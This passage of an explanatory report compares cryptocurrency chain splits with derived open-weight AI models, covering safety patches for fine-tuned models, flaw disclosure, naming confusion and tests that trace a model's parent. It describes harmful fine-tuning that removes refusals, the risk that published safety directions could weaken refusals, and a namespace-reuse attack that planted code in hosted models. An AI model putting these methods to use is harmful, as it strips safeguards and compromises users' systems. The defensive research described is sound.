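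Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 answers. With only one of them as judge, the measured safety gain could have become a loss for some model families. The prompts used to produce the direction were different from the test prompts but came from the same benchmarks. Han and Takahashi describe the size of their gains as directional only. There is reasonable evidence that the patch makes small models refuse more harmful requests, but only weak evidence on whether it makes a given model better overall.

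### How other repair methods compare

Han and Takahashi ran two earlier methods on the same eight Llama models. RESTA uses a weight difference that its creators obtained by training a deliberately unsafe copy of the official model and subtracting it from the official one, so the official model serves as θ_fixed and the unsafe copy as θ_base. SafetyLock leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's internal state while it runs. The table shows how many points each method added or removed.

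| Method | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| RESTA, at half strength | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |

The plain weight difference did as well overall as the newer method and didn't make the models refuse more harmless questions. It improved safety less, but it was applied at only half strength. Raising the strength causes the problem in the toy example. Li and colleagues applied RESTA at the same strength to two customers' models, one fine-tuned on harmful examples and the other on summarising conversations. As they raised the strength, the first model's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, while the second model's summarisation score fell from 50.4 to 6.3.

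TRACE prepares a safety patch in advance for models that have drifted from their base by different amounts. The company that hosts the models trains a copy of the base for one step on harmful and ordinary examples, which makes it slightly less safe. It then freezes that copy and trains a small patch for one step to restore refusals without spoiling ordinary answers. Repeating these two steps trains the patch to work on models that have drifted a little and on models that have drifted a lot. The company trains one patch for each base and adds it to every customer's model without adjustment.

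Li and colleagues tested TRACE on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning them on 100 to 1,000 harmful examples. TRACE raised the share of safe answers to harmful requests from between 2% and 18% to 100%. On models fine-tuned for harmless tasks, it changed task scores by half a point or less. When the training data mixed harmful and useful examples, at least 94% of answers were safe with TRACE, and task scores changed by at most 1.7 points.

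These figures look far better than those for the Safety Direction Adapter, but the tests differ. Li and colleagues did all the fine-tuning themselves and checked usefulness on summaries, database queries and school maths, so a patch that made the model refuse sensitive but harmless questions would still score well. They leave finer judgements about where refusal should begin to later work. The tests on public models measured those judgements and found that patches often made them worse.

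*SafeGene* (2026) takes another approach to models that have drifted by different amounts. It distils safe behaviour from a teacher model into a reusable adapter, then uses a few safety examples to adjust the adapter's strength layer by layer for each target model. This adjustment should help with heavily tuned models, but someone has to do it for every derived model. A host could automate the work for its customers, while on a public hub it would fall to thousands of separate makers.

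### Finding the makers of derived models

Someone has to apply these patches to each published model, so the makers of derived models have to hear about the flaw. Anyone who wants to warn them all, as researchers warned the developers of coins with the duplicate-input bug, first needs a list of the derived models.

Han and Takahashi found 2,688 derivatives by searching tags, so anyone could repeat the search. The list is partial because it covers only fine-tunes and adapters and misses any whose uploader did not name the parent. The counts also depend on the search. Hugging Face's page for Llama-3.2-1B showed 1,462 fine-tunes and adapters, plus 25 merges and 230 quantized copies, while the researchers' search found 1,253 fine-tunes and adapters. Better lineage records would make the list more complete, but they would not show whether each model's maker still maintains it.

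Anyone can report a flaw in a comment on a model's Hugging Face page, but the comment is public, so attackers can learn of the flaw as soon as the model's maker does. Many makers may never read the comment. Most model pages have no discussion, and even the maintainers of ordinary software forks seldom answer such reports.

The hub is better placed to warn users because it knows which models declare a particular parent. It could show a warning on all their pages, so a user who had never heard of the flaw would see it before downloading. It can also take models down. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. But deleting a flawed base without offering the repaired one makes some descendants harder to fix. The base's users need θ_base to compute the weight difference, and people who load an adapter need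 a parent to load it on.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends both halting downloads of a harmful model to slow its spread and replacing it with a safer version so that people abandon the old one sooner. It also says that the main obstacle to using tools that trace a model's ancestry is probably getting hubs to adopt them.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published by Concordia AI and Z.AI, similarly concludes that after release, hubs and the companies that deploy a model are the main remaining places to control access. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, benefits if others carry this burden, although the framework also gives developers a long list of duties before release. Researchers with no such interest describe the problem in the same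 way.

### Disclosing a flaw in a model

Software developers often handle flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the people who can repair the flaw and publishes it later. Bitcoin's experience suggests that coordinated disclosure for derived models would require each maintained model to have a contact who can receive private reports. The people who receive a report would need a patch that fits their version, a date by which to apply it, and a test that shows whether their model has the flaw.

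A test for a model's flaw is harder to share safely than the one Bitcoin Core's developers published in 2018, which showed only the less dangerous effect of their bug. The natural test for a model is the prompt that produces the harmful answer, but that prompt is also an attack that may work on every unrepaired descendant. A weight patch probably reveals less than a one-word change in code, because nobody can identify the flaw by looking at small changes to a few billion numbers.

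Han and Takahashi warn that people could use their repair's safety directions to weaken refusals, so they plan to release the directions in stages after a review. But a repair for public models helps only if anyone who runs one can download it. A hub could avoid this conflict by patching the copies it hosts and offering the patched files, but the makers might object to the hub changing their models.

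Published plans for this still lack detail. Casper and colleagues say incident reporting matters for open-weight models, but their paper covers only technical safeguards. Tse and colleagues recommend shared early-warning and incident-response arrangements, while accepting that these will not let developers see all downstream activity. Both proposals require someone to decide who receives a report about a model with hundreds of descendants. Bitcoin's developers never settled who should receive such reports either, and in 2018 they decided within a few hours whom to warn.

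### Repairs that every descendant inherits

Every copy of a model starts with the changes its developer made before publishing the weights, so those changes don't have to be distributed separately. The best-supported example is removing dangerous material, such as texts on biological weapons, from the data a model is first trained on. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which models trained this way resisted harmful fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in that work, considers the two most important measures for open-weight models to be data filtering and audits in which outsiders get full access to the weights.

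According to Casper and colleagues, filtering whole fields of science or engineering out of the training data seems to give lasting protection, but filtering out examples of simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. Filtering would therefore not fix a behavior such as failing to refuse when a request is phrased as fiction. Tse and colleagues add that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt or let the model search for it.

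Developers can also find flaws while they still control every copy. In August 2026 Z.AI let selected security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then opened access more widely through an API, and released the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it released them, Z.AI could repair a flaw for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Staged release does not help with flaws that people discover after the weights are out, and Bitcoin's duplicate-input bug went unnoticed for almost two years.

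### Late or never

The repair studies for models do not provide figures comparable to the patch delays in cryptocurrency forks. Han and Takahashi applied their patch to other people's models in their own laboratory, and Li and colleagues made the models they repaired. Neither study tracked which descendants adopted a developer's fix, or when. They show only how well a repair could work after it arrives.

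Indirect evidence suggests that most published fine-tunes never receive a fix. A fine-tune's weights stay the same until its maker uploads new ones, and makers seem to lose interest quickly, since discussion on a model's Hugging Face page usually dies down within weeks. If a developer publishes a fix three months after release, many makers will have moved on. This is an inference from comments, though, and a maker can update a model without discussing it.

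The closest equivalent to rebasing a coin on newer Bitcoin code is to repeat the fine-tuning on a newer base model, which makers often want to do anyway because the newer base is more capable. The fix then comes in a new model, often with a new name, and the old file keeps its flaw. Users get the fix late, and only if they switch to the new model.

Researchers could measure this without the makers' help. They would pick a popular base model with a dated repair, list its tagged descendants on a model hub and check each one's file history. A full fine-tune whose weights have not changed since before the repair cannot contain it. For the others, they could run the prompts that exposed the flaw and compare the answers with the repaired base's. This would give a count of unrepaired models, like the earlier count of unpatched coins, though it would miss copies that companies run privately.

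## Names, tickers and technical separation after a split

Anyone who warns people about a flawed version has to say which version they mean. This is harder after a chain split, because both sides may claim the same name and nobody owns it. People can give the two coins different names, or change the payment format so that one chain's software rejects payments meant for the other. These changes are separate, and some chains whose coins have different names still accept copies of each other's payments.

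### Who chooses the letters

Exchanges, wallets and price sites each decide what name and ticker to show for a coin. Neither is part of the coin's ledger, and no node checks them. When a coin with the ticker BCHA became eCash (XEC) in 2021, its developers, Bitcoin ABC, told holders that nothing would change on the blockchain and that they didn't need to swap anything. Wallets and exchanges showed the new name and counted each old coin as 1,000,000 new units.

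Before a split, exchanges often announce which chain will get the existing name or ticker, and on what condition. Ahead of the planned SegWit2x fork of November 2017, Bitfinex said the existing chain would keep the ticker BTC even if the new chain had more hash rate. Coinbase said it would use the name Bitcoin for whichever chain had accumulated more work. If most miners had moved to SegWit2x, BTC could have meant one coin on Bitfinex and another on Coinbase. The organisers cancelled the fork before the exchanges had to resolve this conflict.

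Custodians, which store coins for other businesses, make similar promises. Before August 2026, Ripple told its custody customers that it was neutral on BIP-110, ran standard Bitcoin Core and would follow the majority chain. It also said it would not support eCash, a separate fork of Bitcoin planned for that month, at launch.

When two coins share a ticker, the one with the larger market usually keeps it. BlakeBitcoin, a small coin unrelated to Dashjr's BLAKE2b chain, launched with the ticker BBTC. CoinDesk's price page lists it as BLAKEBTC because a more heavily traded asset already used BBTC.

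### Who got BCH

Bitcoin Cash had two tickers when it launched in August 2017. Bittrex and Binance listed it as BCC, which was already the ticker of BitConnect, a lending scheme that collapsed a few months later. Kraken and Bitfinex used BCH. Everyone agreed on which coin they were trading, so having two tickers was inconvenient but didn't cause a dispute, and BCH became the usual one.

In November 2018 Bitcoin ABC and Bitcoin SV both claimed to be Bitcoin Cash, and exchanges had to choose which would keep the BCH ticker. Poloniex put off the choice by opening trading before the split under two provisional codes, BCHABC and BCHSV, so customers could buy either side before the exchange had decided which was the original. Other exchanges waited to see which chain gained more work and kept a higher price. The result of this "hash war" gave them a public reason for assigning BCH to Bitcoin ABC's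 chain and BSV to its rival.

Bitcoin ABC's developers, who had won the BCH ticker in the 2018 split, lost it when Bitcoin Cash split again in November 2020. The larger chain kept BCH, and the coin on Bitcoin ABC's smaller chain became BCHA until the developers renamed it eCash in July 2021, according to Moralis Academy. In both splits, exchanges gave the BCH ticker to the chain that most miners and traders used, regardless of which developers maintained it.

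### Two coins called eCash

In April 2026 Paul Sztorc, who runs LayerTwo Labs, announced a hard fork of Bitcoin that would give holders one new coin for each bitcoin. The new chain would include drivechains, his design for attaching other ledgers to Bitcoin, which Bitcoin's community had not adopted. He left the word "Bitcoin" out of the name to avoid the fate of Bitcoin Cash, according to ForkLog's *Developer Announces Bitcoin Hard Fork and Distribution of Satoshi’s Coins* (2026). But the name he chose, eCash, with the ticker ECX, started a different dispute.

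Several projects already used the name eCash. Protos' *Paul Sztorc’s Bitcoin hard fork will reassign Satoshi coins* traces it to one of the first digital cash projects, which the cryptographer David Chaum created before Bitcoin existed. The podcaster Peter McCormack objected that people already used the word for Bitcoin payments through Cashu and Fedi. Supporters of XEC also objected and were told that the word was generic.

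XEC and ECX are especially easy to confuse because both copied Bitcoin's ledger. Someone who held one bitcoin before August 2017 and never moved it can use the same key to claim 1,000,000 XEC, inherited through Bitcoin Cash, and one ECX. At the April XEC price given in *Top Bitcoin dev is launching a new BTC fork* (Wright, 2026), the million units were worth about $7. Wright warned that copied tickers and fake support pages could lead people to the wrong coin.

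The launch date is another source of confusion. Sztorc's first announcement set the fork for August 2026, near block 964,000. On 7 August his project published a schedule with three stages instead. Fireblocks' *Advisory for raw signing users on the Bitcoin eCash ECX fork* (2026), written by a custody company, gives these estimates:

| Stage | Block | Expected date | What holders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
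| Alpha | 963,648 | 23 August | Provisional coins |
| Beta | 967,680 | 20 September | Provisional coins |
| Permanent chain | 973,728 | 31 October | ECX |

Fireblocks expected the project to destroy the provisional coins and replace them with permanent ones in the last stage. The permanent chain launched on 29 October, two days early. Because the launch was set for a specific block number, the early date implies that Bitcoin's blocks had arrived about every 9.8 minutes since the BIP-110 split, rather than every ten. A report that eCash launched in August refers to the alpha stage or repeats the original plan.

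### An old code for bitcoin

Dashjr's restarted chain had no agreed ticker at the end of August. Its supporters called it Bitcoin-BLAKE2b. One of them, Tauri (2026), proposed XBT, a code traders had long used for bitcoin itself, in *Bitcoin-BLAKE2b should adopt XBT as a ticker*. In September a small exchange listed the coin as XBT.

The bitcoin ticker XBT follows the format of ISO 4217, the international standard for currency codes, in which the first two letters normally stand for a country. BTC doesn't fit because BT is the code for Bhutan. X marks assets that belong to no country, such as gold (XAU), and XBT puts this X before an abbreviation of bitcoin, according to Crypto Valley Journal. XBT is a convention, though, and is not on the standard's official list.

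Tauri argued that BTC already identifies the SHA-256 chain, that financial systems already recognise XBT, that the X suits money that belongs to no country, and that a BTC/XBT market would show which chain people value more. Leaving BTC to the majority chain concedes a lot, since Dashjr refuses to call that chain Bitcoin. The familiarity of XBT is also a reason to avoid it, because a program that treats XBT as bitcoin could show the price of one coin beside a balance of the other. That risk is probably smaller now that some businesses have dropped the code. Coinigy told users of its trading platform about one such change in *Kraken changes ticker symbol from XBT to BTC* (2021).

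### What trademark law has settled

A trademark protects a name that tells buyers which business a product comes from, so the concept fits bitcoin poorly because no business makes it. *The Intersection of FinTechs and Trademark Law* (Ofodile, 2020) covers the legal risks people run when they launch a coin, and leaves the question of whether anyone can register a coin's name to another paper.

Companies with existing brands have brought most of the lawsuits she discusses. Alibaba sued the Dubai-based Alibabacoin Foundation in April 2018 and won a preliminary injunction that October. After Vice Media demanded that the makers of Vice Industry Token stop using its name, the makers asked a court to declare that they had not infringed its trademark. Blockchain Luxembourg sued the French company Paymium for using the name Blockchain.io.

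These cases are good evidence that a company can stop a coin from using its brand, at least in the United States. They don't show whether the majority side of a split could stop the minority from using "Bitcoin", because none of them was a dispute between groups that had once shared a ledger. Many people have applied to register trademarks containing the word, but owning a trademark for a bitcoin wallet is different from owning the name of the currency.

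The reply to XEC's supporters, that "ecash" is a generic term, would matter in court because a word that buyers understand as a type of product cannot be a trademark for that product. Chaum's project and Cashu both support this reply. The XEC developers would have to show that buyers connect the word with their coin in particular.

### How someone copies a payment to the other chain

Even a perfect ticker would not have protected people who moved coins after these splits, because nodes read signatures rather than names. A Bitcoin payment identifies the coins it spends by the transaction that created them, and says where they should go. In the ordinary format, nothing in it names a chain. Suppose Alice owned two bitcoins before a split:

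1. After the split, both ledgers list her two coins under the same key.
2. She sells the two coins on the smaller chain to Bob and signs a payment to his address.
3. The smaller chain's nodes check the signature and accept the payment.
4. Bob sends an exact copy to the main chain's nodes. The coins are unspent there too and the signature is valid, so those nodes also accept it.

Alice has sold Bob two cheap coins and also given him two bitcoins. Anyone can copy her transaction to the other chain, but the bitcoins still go to the address she signed for, so Bob is the one with a reason to do it. The same thing can happen in reverse, as Kruw (2026) explained in *Replay protection conditions/solutions* three months before the BIP-110 split.

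A coin can no longer be replayed once its owner has spent it differently on each chain, which holders call splitting their coins. Kruw describes two ways to start. The owner can include a little of a new block reward, which exists on only one chain, in the payment. Or the owner can make a payment that breaks one of the other chain's rules, so that chain's nodes reject the copy.

Neither way of separating coins worked well in August. Miners must wait 100 blocks before they can spend a reward, and they found fewer than ten on the BIP-110 branch before its restart. The branch's limits on data would take effect only at block 965,664, about 4,000 blocks after it stalled, so until then a payment with too much data was still valid there.

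Some holders used a third method, the lock time, a field that stops miners from including a payment before a given block. A guide from eCash (2022), the XEC project, describes using it to separate XEC from Bitcoin Cash. The XEC chain was behind in block height, so a payment locked to Bitcoin Cash's current height could not confirm on the XEC chain for a few days. The owner had to send the XEC coins elsewhere in that time, because a copy of the payment would become valid once the XEC chain reached the chosen block.

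### Ethereum's chain numbers

Ethereum's split in July 2016 exposed exchanges to replay attacks, in which someone copies a payment from one chain and submits it on the other. Ethereum records balances by account and numbers each account's payments so that nobody can submit the same payment twice on one chain. Right after the split, every account outside the DAO rescue had the same balance and next payment number on both chains, so a payment signed for one was also valid on the other.

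Some exchanges ignored the old chain, Ethereum Classic, although their accounts still contained its coins. A customer could deposit ether, withdraw it, and copy the exchange's withdrawal onto the old chain, which sent the customer the exchange's classic coins too. The Chinese exchange Yunbi lost 40,000 coins this way and covered the loss. Another exchange, BTC-e, said users had drained its holdings and called Ethereum Classic a scam. Programmers published splitter contracts, which sent coins to a new account on only one chain, but every holder and exchange had to use them separately for each account.

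EIP-155, an Ethereum improvement proposal, added a chain number to the data that the owner signs. Ethereum's number is 1 and Ethereum Classic's is 61. The signature also contains a value that reveals the number:

v = 2 × chain number + 35 or 36

The signature value v is 37 or 38 on Ethereum and 157 or 158 on Ethereum Classic. If someone changes v to make a payment copied from one chain look valid on the other, the signature no longer matches, because the owner signed the original chain's ID.

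Ethereum adopted the rule in November 2016 and Ethereum Classic in January 2017. Between those dates, Ethereum Classic's nodes rejected payments in the new format, but a payment signed in the old format on Ethereum Classic could still go through on Ethereum. Both chains continued to accept the old format afterwards, so holders were protected only if their wallets used the new one.

Programs running on a chain can also undo the protection. When Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, some miners continued the old chain as a separate coin with its own chain number. An attacker moved 200 ether through a bridge, a program that transfers coins between chains, then replayed the bridge's message on the miners' chain and received 200 of its coins. The replay worked because the bridge relied on a stored chain number instead of checking which chain it was on.

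### Why some groups leave the protection out

Bitcoin Cash separated from Bitcoin more strictly than Ethereum Classic did from Ethereum. From its first block, it required a new flag in every signature and changed what the signature covered, so each chain's nodes rejected the other's payments. D-Central's *Replay protection* notes that adding such a flag changes the consensus rules.

People who say that their chain is the real Bitcoin want existing wallets to work on it without changes. A mandatory replay-protection marker breaks those wallets, so adding one is a concession about the name. The SegWit2x organisers, who wanted to move all of Bitcoin to their rules, did not add one. The BIP-110 side also launched without protection, and a participant in the forum thread *Universal opt-in replay protection* (2026) called the omission intentional.

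Another participant defended payments that work on both chains because they let people keep paying each other without picking a side before anyone knows which chain will last. This is a fair argument for people who never want to sell either coin, but a poor one for those who do, because they may give away the coin they meant to keep.

Different splits have left holders with very different protection:

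| Smaller and larger coin | Copying the smaller coin's payment to the larger chain | Copying the larger coin's payment to the smaller chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic and Ethereum, July 2016 | Works | Works |
| The same coins, December 2016 | Works | Fails if the wallet signs the chain number |
| Bitcoin Cash and Bitcoin | Fails | Fails |
| eCash (XEC) and Bitcoin Cash | Works for unsplit coins | Works for unsplit coins |
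| Restarted BLAKE2b chain and Bitcoin | Fails if the owner opts in | Works for unsplit coins |
| eCash (ECX) and Bitcoin | Should fail with the official wallet | Works for unsplit coins |

eCash has had its own name and ticker (XEC) since 2021, but Bitcoin ABC's *eCash* page still tells holders to split coins from before the 2020 split. It also warns that thieves publish fake splitting tools, so the lack of replay protection exposes holders to theft when they try to split their coins.

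### The warnings of 2026

The restarted BLAKE2b chain offers a new signature format with one-way replay protection, according to *Bitcoin BLAKE2B Chain Split Changes*, a thread on a Bitcoin Cash research forum. The new format is optional and old signatures remain valid, so existing Bitcoin payments could still move coins on the restarted chain, despite its new mining algorithm and block header.

Sztorc's fork has a similar design. He said the default eCash software should stop a sale of ECX from also being valid on Bitcoin. But an ordinary bitcoin payment may also move the holder's ECX to the same recipient, and Fireblocks considers this deliberate. If the recipient is an exchange that doesn't support ECX, the holder probably can't get the ECX back.

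People who don't want ECX lose nothing, and Fireblocks tells them to do nothing. Customers who try to claim the new coins risk spending their bitcoin by accident. Fireblocks stores keys in a form that customers cannot export to the official eCash wallet, so they would have to construct and sign the payment by hand, without the wallet's protection. If the payment spends coins that exist on both chains, it may also be a valid bitcoin payment. Fireblocks advises including coins that exist only on the ECX chain, and leaves customers to check that those coins don't also exist on the Bitcoin chain.

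### Signing for a particular block

Chain numbers protect people only if the two sides use different ones. A group that claims to be the original can keep the old number, and its supporters will see no reason to change it. The day after the BIP-110 split, the pseudonymous developer Moonsettler proposed that Bitcoin owners sign the hash of a recent block instead. This would work even if both sides claimed to be the original, because blocks they mined separately would have different hashes.

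In Moonsettler's version, a payment could include the 32-byte hash of an earlier block, and nodes would reject the payment unless that block was in their chain. The rule could help even if only Bitcoin's nodes enforced it, because a holder could name a block from the other chain. Bitcoin's nodes would then reject the payment, while the other chain's nodes would ignore the rule and accept it. Towns suggested giving the block's height and only the end of its hash, which would cut the data from 34 bytes to 6 (Bitcoin Optech, 2026).

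A payment tied to a block can also become invalid without a contentious fork, if nodes drop that block after an ordinary tie between miners. The developer Sjors wrote a prototype that accepts only blocks at least 100 deep, the same wait that miners face before spending their rewards. The signature covers the block's hash, but the hash is not included in the payment, so the payment's effective size grows by less than two bytes. This design also makes the protection hard for a hostile fork to remove, because the fork's nodes would need the other chain's block headers to check the signatures.

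One participant objected that people could use payments valid on only one chain to bribe miners to extend that chain. Sjors's version also needs a new type of output, so he suggested adding it alongside another upgrade, such as the one for post-quantum signatures. Bitcoin would have to adopt his version well before the next contentious split, and it cannot protect coins that stay in the old outputs.

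## Names and proof of descent for derived models

An Ethereum transaction can include its chain's ID in the data the owner signs, so any node can check which chain it was signed for. A derived model's name is text its maker chose, with no technical link to the parent model. Anyone who wants to know where a model came from has to trust the maker's claim or test the model.

### How derived models get their names

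On Hugging Face, a model's name consists of the publisher's account name and a title, as in Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B. Account names are unique, but publishers can write anything in the title. They can also name the parent model in a metadata field, but Hugging Face doesn't require or verify this.

Most makers of derived models seem to put the parent's name in the title. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) lists 56 models from seven families to test a method for tracing descent. Without each family's base model and main instruction-tuned version, 42 models remain, and 39 of their titles contain the family's name. The exceptions are oxy-1-small and Luth-1.7B-Instruct, which descend from Qwen, and AQUA-7B, which descends from Mistral. The researchers preferred well-documented models, so titles across the whole hub are probably less informative.

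A model's name can mislead even when it includes a model family. Regulus-Qwen3-R1-Llama-Distill-1.7B contains the names of three families, and only someone who knows the naming conventions could guess that its weights come from Qwen3.

### Several families under one label

According to Willison, DeepSeek released six small models alongside R1 in January 2025, four built on Qwen 2.5 and two on Llama 3. DeepSeek's names for them included both the teacher model and the base model, as in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

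Many people got these models through Ollama, a program for running models on a home computer, which shortened their names to "deepseek-r1" followed by a size. Typing "deepseek-r1:7b" downloaded a Qwen model, and "deepseek-r1:70b" a Llama model. Only the 671-billion-parameter version was R1 itself, and Ollama added it after the small ones. Most people who tried "DeepSeek-R1" on a laptop that winter were therefore judging a Qwen or Llama model trained to imitate R1's reasoning.

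The label's meaning also changed. In January the 8-billion-parameter version descended from Llama 3.1. In May DeepSeek released R1-0528 with a new 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen 3, and Ollama put it under the existing label, which Willison said added to the confusion. The command "deepseek-r1:8b" now fetches the Qwen model, so two people who ran it a few months apart could have had models with different parents and licences. Ollama's download count for the label, 69 million at one point and 74.1 million later, combines all these models.

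### A product that left out its parent

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched the coding model Composer 2 without saying it was built on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that a developer named Fynn found an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in a response from Cursor's API. Cursor then confirmed the model's origin, and its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch post should have named Kimi. Moonshot said the use was authorised under a commercial partnership arranged with help from the hosting company Fireworks AI, so the complaint was about disclosure.

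eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. That added training may explain why Composer 2 performs differently from Kimi. But it started from Kimi's weights, so Composer 2 could still have inherited Kimi's flaws, and a customer would want to know that. Cursor named the base in its later technical paper, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how it used the same recipe for Composer 2.5.

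Outsiders learned that Composer was derived from Kimi only because a response accidentally included an identifier. Cursor does not publish Composer's weights, so outsiders would otherwise have had to infer the parent model from Composer's answers.

### Names that strangers could register

A correct name can lead to the wrong model if the publisher gives up its account. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old title. Programs that fetch models by name would then download the replacement. The researchers found names that could be reused this way in thousands of open-source projects.

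The problem is harder to notice when a company has first moved its models to another account, for instance after a takeover. The hub redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the company then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and the programs receive the stranger's model without interruption.

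Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both services still offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered some of the deleted account names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own server. When the services ran these models, the researchers gained access to the environment that hosted them. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks customers from deploying them.

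Each cryptocurrency exchange decides whether a dead coin's ticker can go to another coin, but here the model hub gave a dead account's name to whoever asked first.

Each model on the hub is a Git repository, so programmers can protect themselves by having their programs request a particular commit by its hash as well as the model by its name. A stranger who takes over the name cannot produce a commit with the same hash, so the program would stop with an error instead of loading the wrong model.

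### Naming by licence

Some developers use licences to control the names of derived models. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a model made with Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. The rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, so a Qwen model fine-tuned on Llama's answers would need a name starting with "Llama" too. A name that follows the rule therefore doesn't show whose weights the model contains.

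There seems to be no published count of how many makers comply. DeepSeek did not follow the wording, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has "Llama" near the end. All six other derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B on the list by Zhang and colleagues have "Llama" in the title, but only four begin with it. The other two begin with "Meta-Llama" and "flowertune-medical-lora". This small sample suggests that makers often name the parent without following the exact rule. But surveying titles won't reveal the makers who ignored the rule altogether, because their titles don't identify the models as Llama derivatives.

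Most popular models have no such rule. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive open-source licences, most often Apache 2.0. Apache 2.0 takes nearly the opposite approach to Meta's, since it grants no right to use the developer's product names except to describe where the work came from.

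### Hashes, signatures and declared parents

A hash shows whether two files are identical, and a digital signature adds proof of who approved the file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature stays valid if someone uploads the file elsewhere, changes its title or takes over the account. If the services that Saraf and Balassiano tested had accepted only models signed with the original publisher's key, the takeover would have failed.

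Any edit to a model's weights changes the hash, so the parent's signature doesn't cover a derived model. The maker of the derived model can sign the new file, but that signature proves only who published it.

A maker could also sign a statement containing the parent's hash, the child's hash and the method used. The statement would resemble the parent hash in a block header. For quantization and merging, others could usually check it by repeating the calculation with the same software, settings and parent files, then comparing hashes. Fine-tuning is harder to check because repeating it takes the training data and a lot of computing power, and often gives slightly different weights, so outsiders would usually have to trust the statement.

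The hub stores the parent field separately from the weights, so editing the weights does not change it, but many makers leave it empty. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. The hub once asked volunteers to help fill in the gaps. An empty field is not evidence that a maker is hiding something, since the model may be original or the uploader may not have bothered to name a parent.

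### Tests that compare weights

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a child's weights stay much closer to its parent's than to those of an independently trained model. Bin Adil and Aamir measured this closeness with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. A copy of Mistral-7B quantized to 4 bits scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

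Their tool, modelDNA, compares a model with 37 base models. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, sampling the same positions in every model of the same shape. It combines four measures of similarity into a probability and reports a match only at 0.9 or above. The researchers tested it on 13 models whose parents the publishers had documented and on 107 unrelated pairs. It identified the correct parent all 13 times and reported no false matches. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.66. With only 107 unrelated pairs, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%.

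The tool also did well with heavily trained descendants. CodeLlama and a coding version of Qwen, both made by training their base models further on large amounts of new text, scored at least 0.98. It failed on SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had added layers to the base model, because the layers no longer lined up. It reported the mismatch and gave no match.

A reproducible test is especially useful when developers disagree about a model's origin. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied copying, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web. Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool partly because no neutral party could repeat the calculation.

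#### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Most merging methods calculate each weight as a mixture of the parents' weights. For a merge of two models, call the sampled weights of the parents x₁ and x₂ and those of the merge y. Then

y ≈ αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂

and α is the first parent's share. Subtracting x₂ from both sides gives y − x₂ ≈ α(x₁ − x₂), so a program can estimate α from the differences between the models. The subtraction matters because both parents usually descend from the same base and are almost identical, so the raw weights tell the program little about the proportions.

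Monarch-7B is a merge of three models, and its maker published the proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. From the samples alone, modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it labelled the result ambiguous, because the merging method had discarded some of the parents' changes at random, and a fine-tune that is not a merge can leave a similar pattern. modelDNA also needs a list of possible parents. When the list for another model contained its grandparents but not its parent, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 0.44, which reflected shared ancestry rather than merge proportions.

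#### Telling the parent from the child

Similarity between two models doesn't show which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell by comparing both with a third model from the same family.

Suppose models have only two weights, with the parent at (0, 0), one child at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at a right angle, so their cosine is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the other child are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and their cosine is 0.71. Real models behave similarly because fine-tunes made for different purposes tend to change the weights in unrelated directions. So among a parent and its two children, the parent is probably the model from which the directions to the other two are least similar.

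On 176 language models from 16 families, the test picked the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions. It was less accurate, at 82.4%, at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings. The signal also weakens if the child has barely changed from its parent. In the example, the directions from a child at (0.1, 0) to the other two models would have a cosine of only 0.1, and a slight overlap between the two children's training could reverse the result. Li, Zeng and colleagues used the parents that makers had declared on Hugging Face as the correct answers, so any false declarations would make the accuracy figures less trustworthy.

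### A test that needs only the answers

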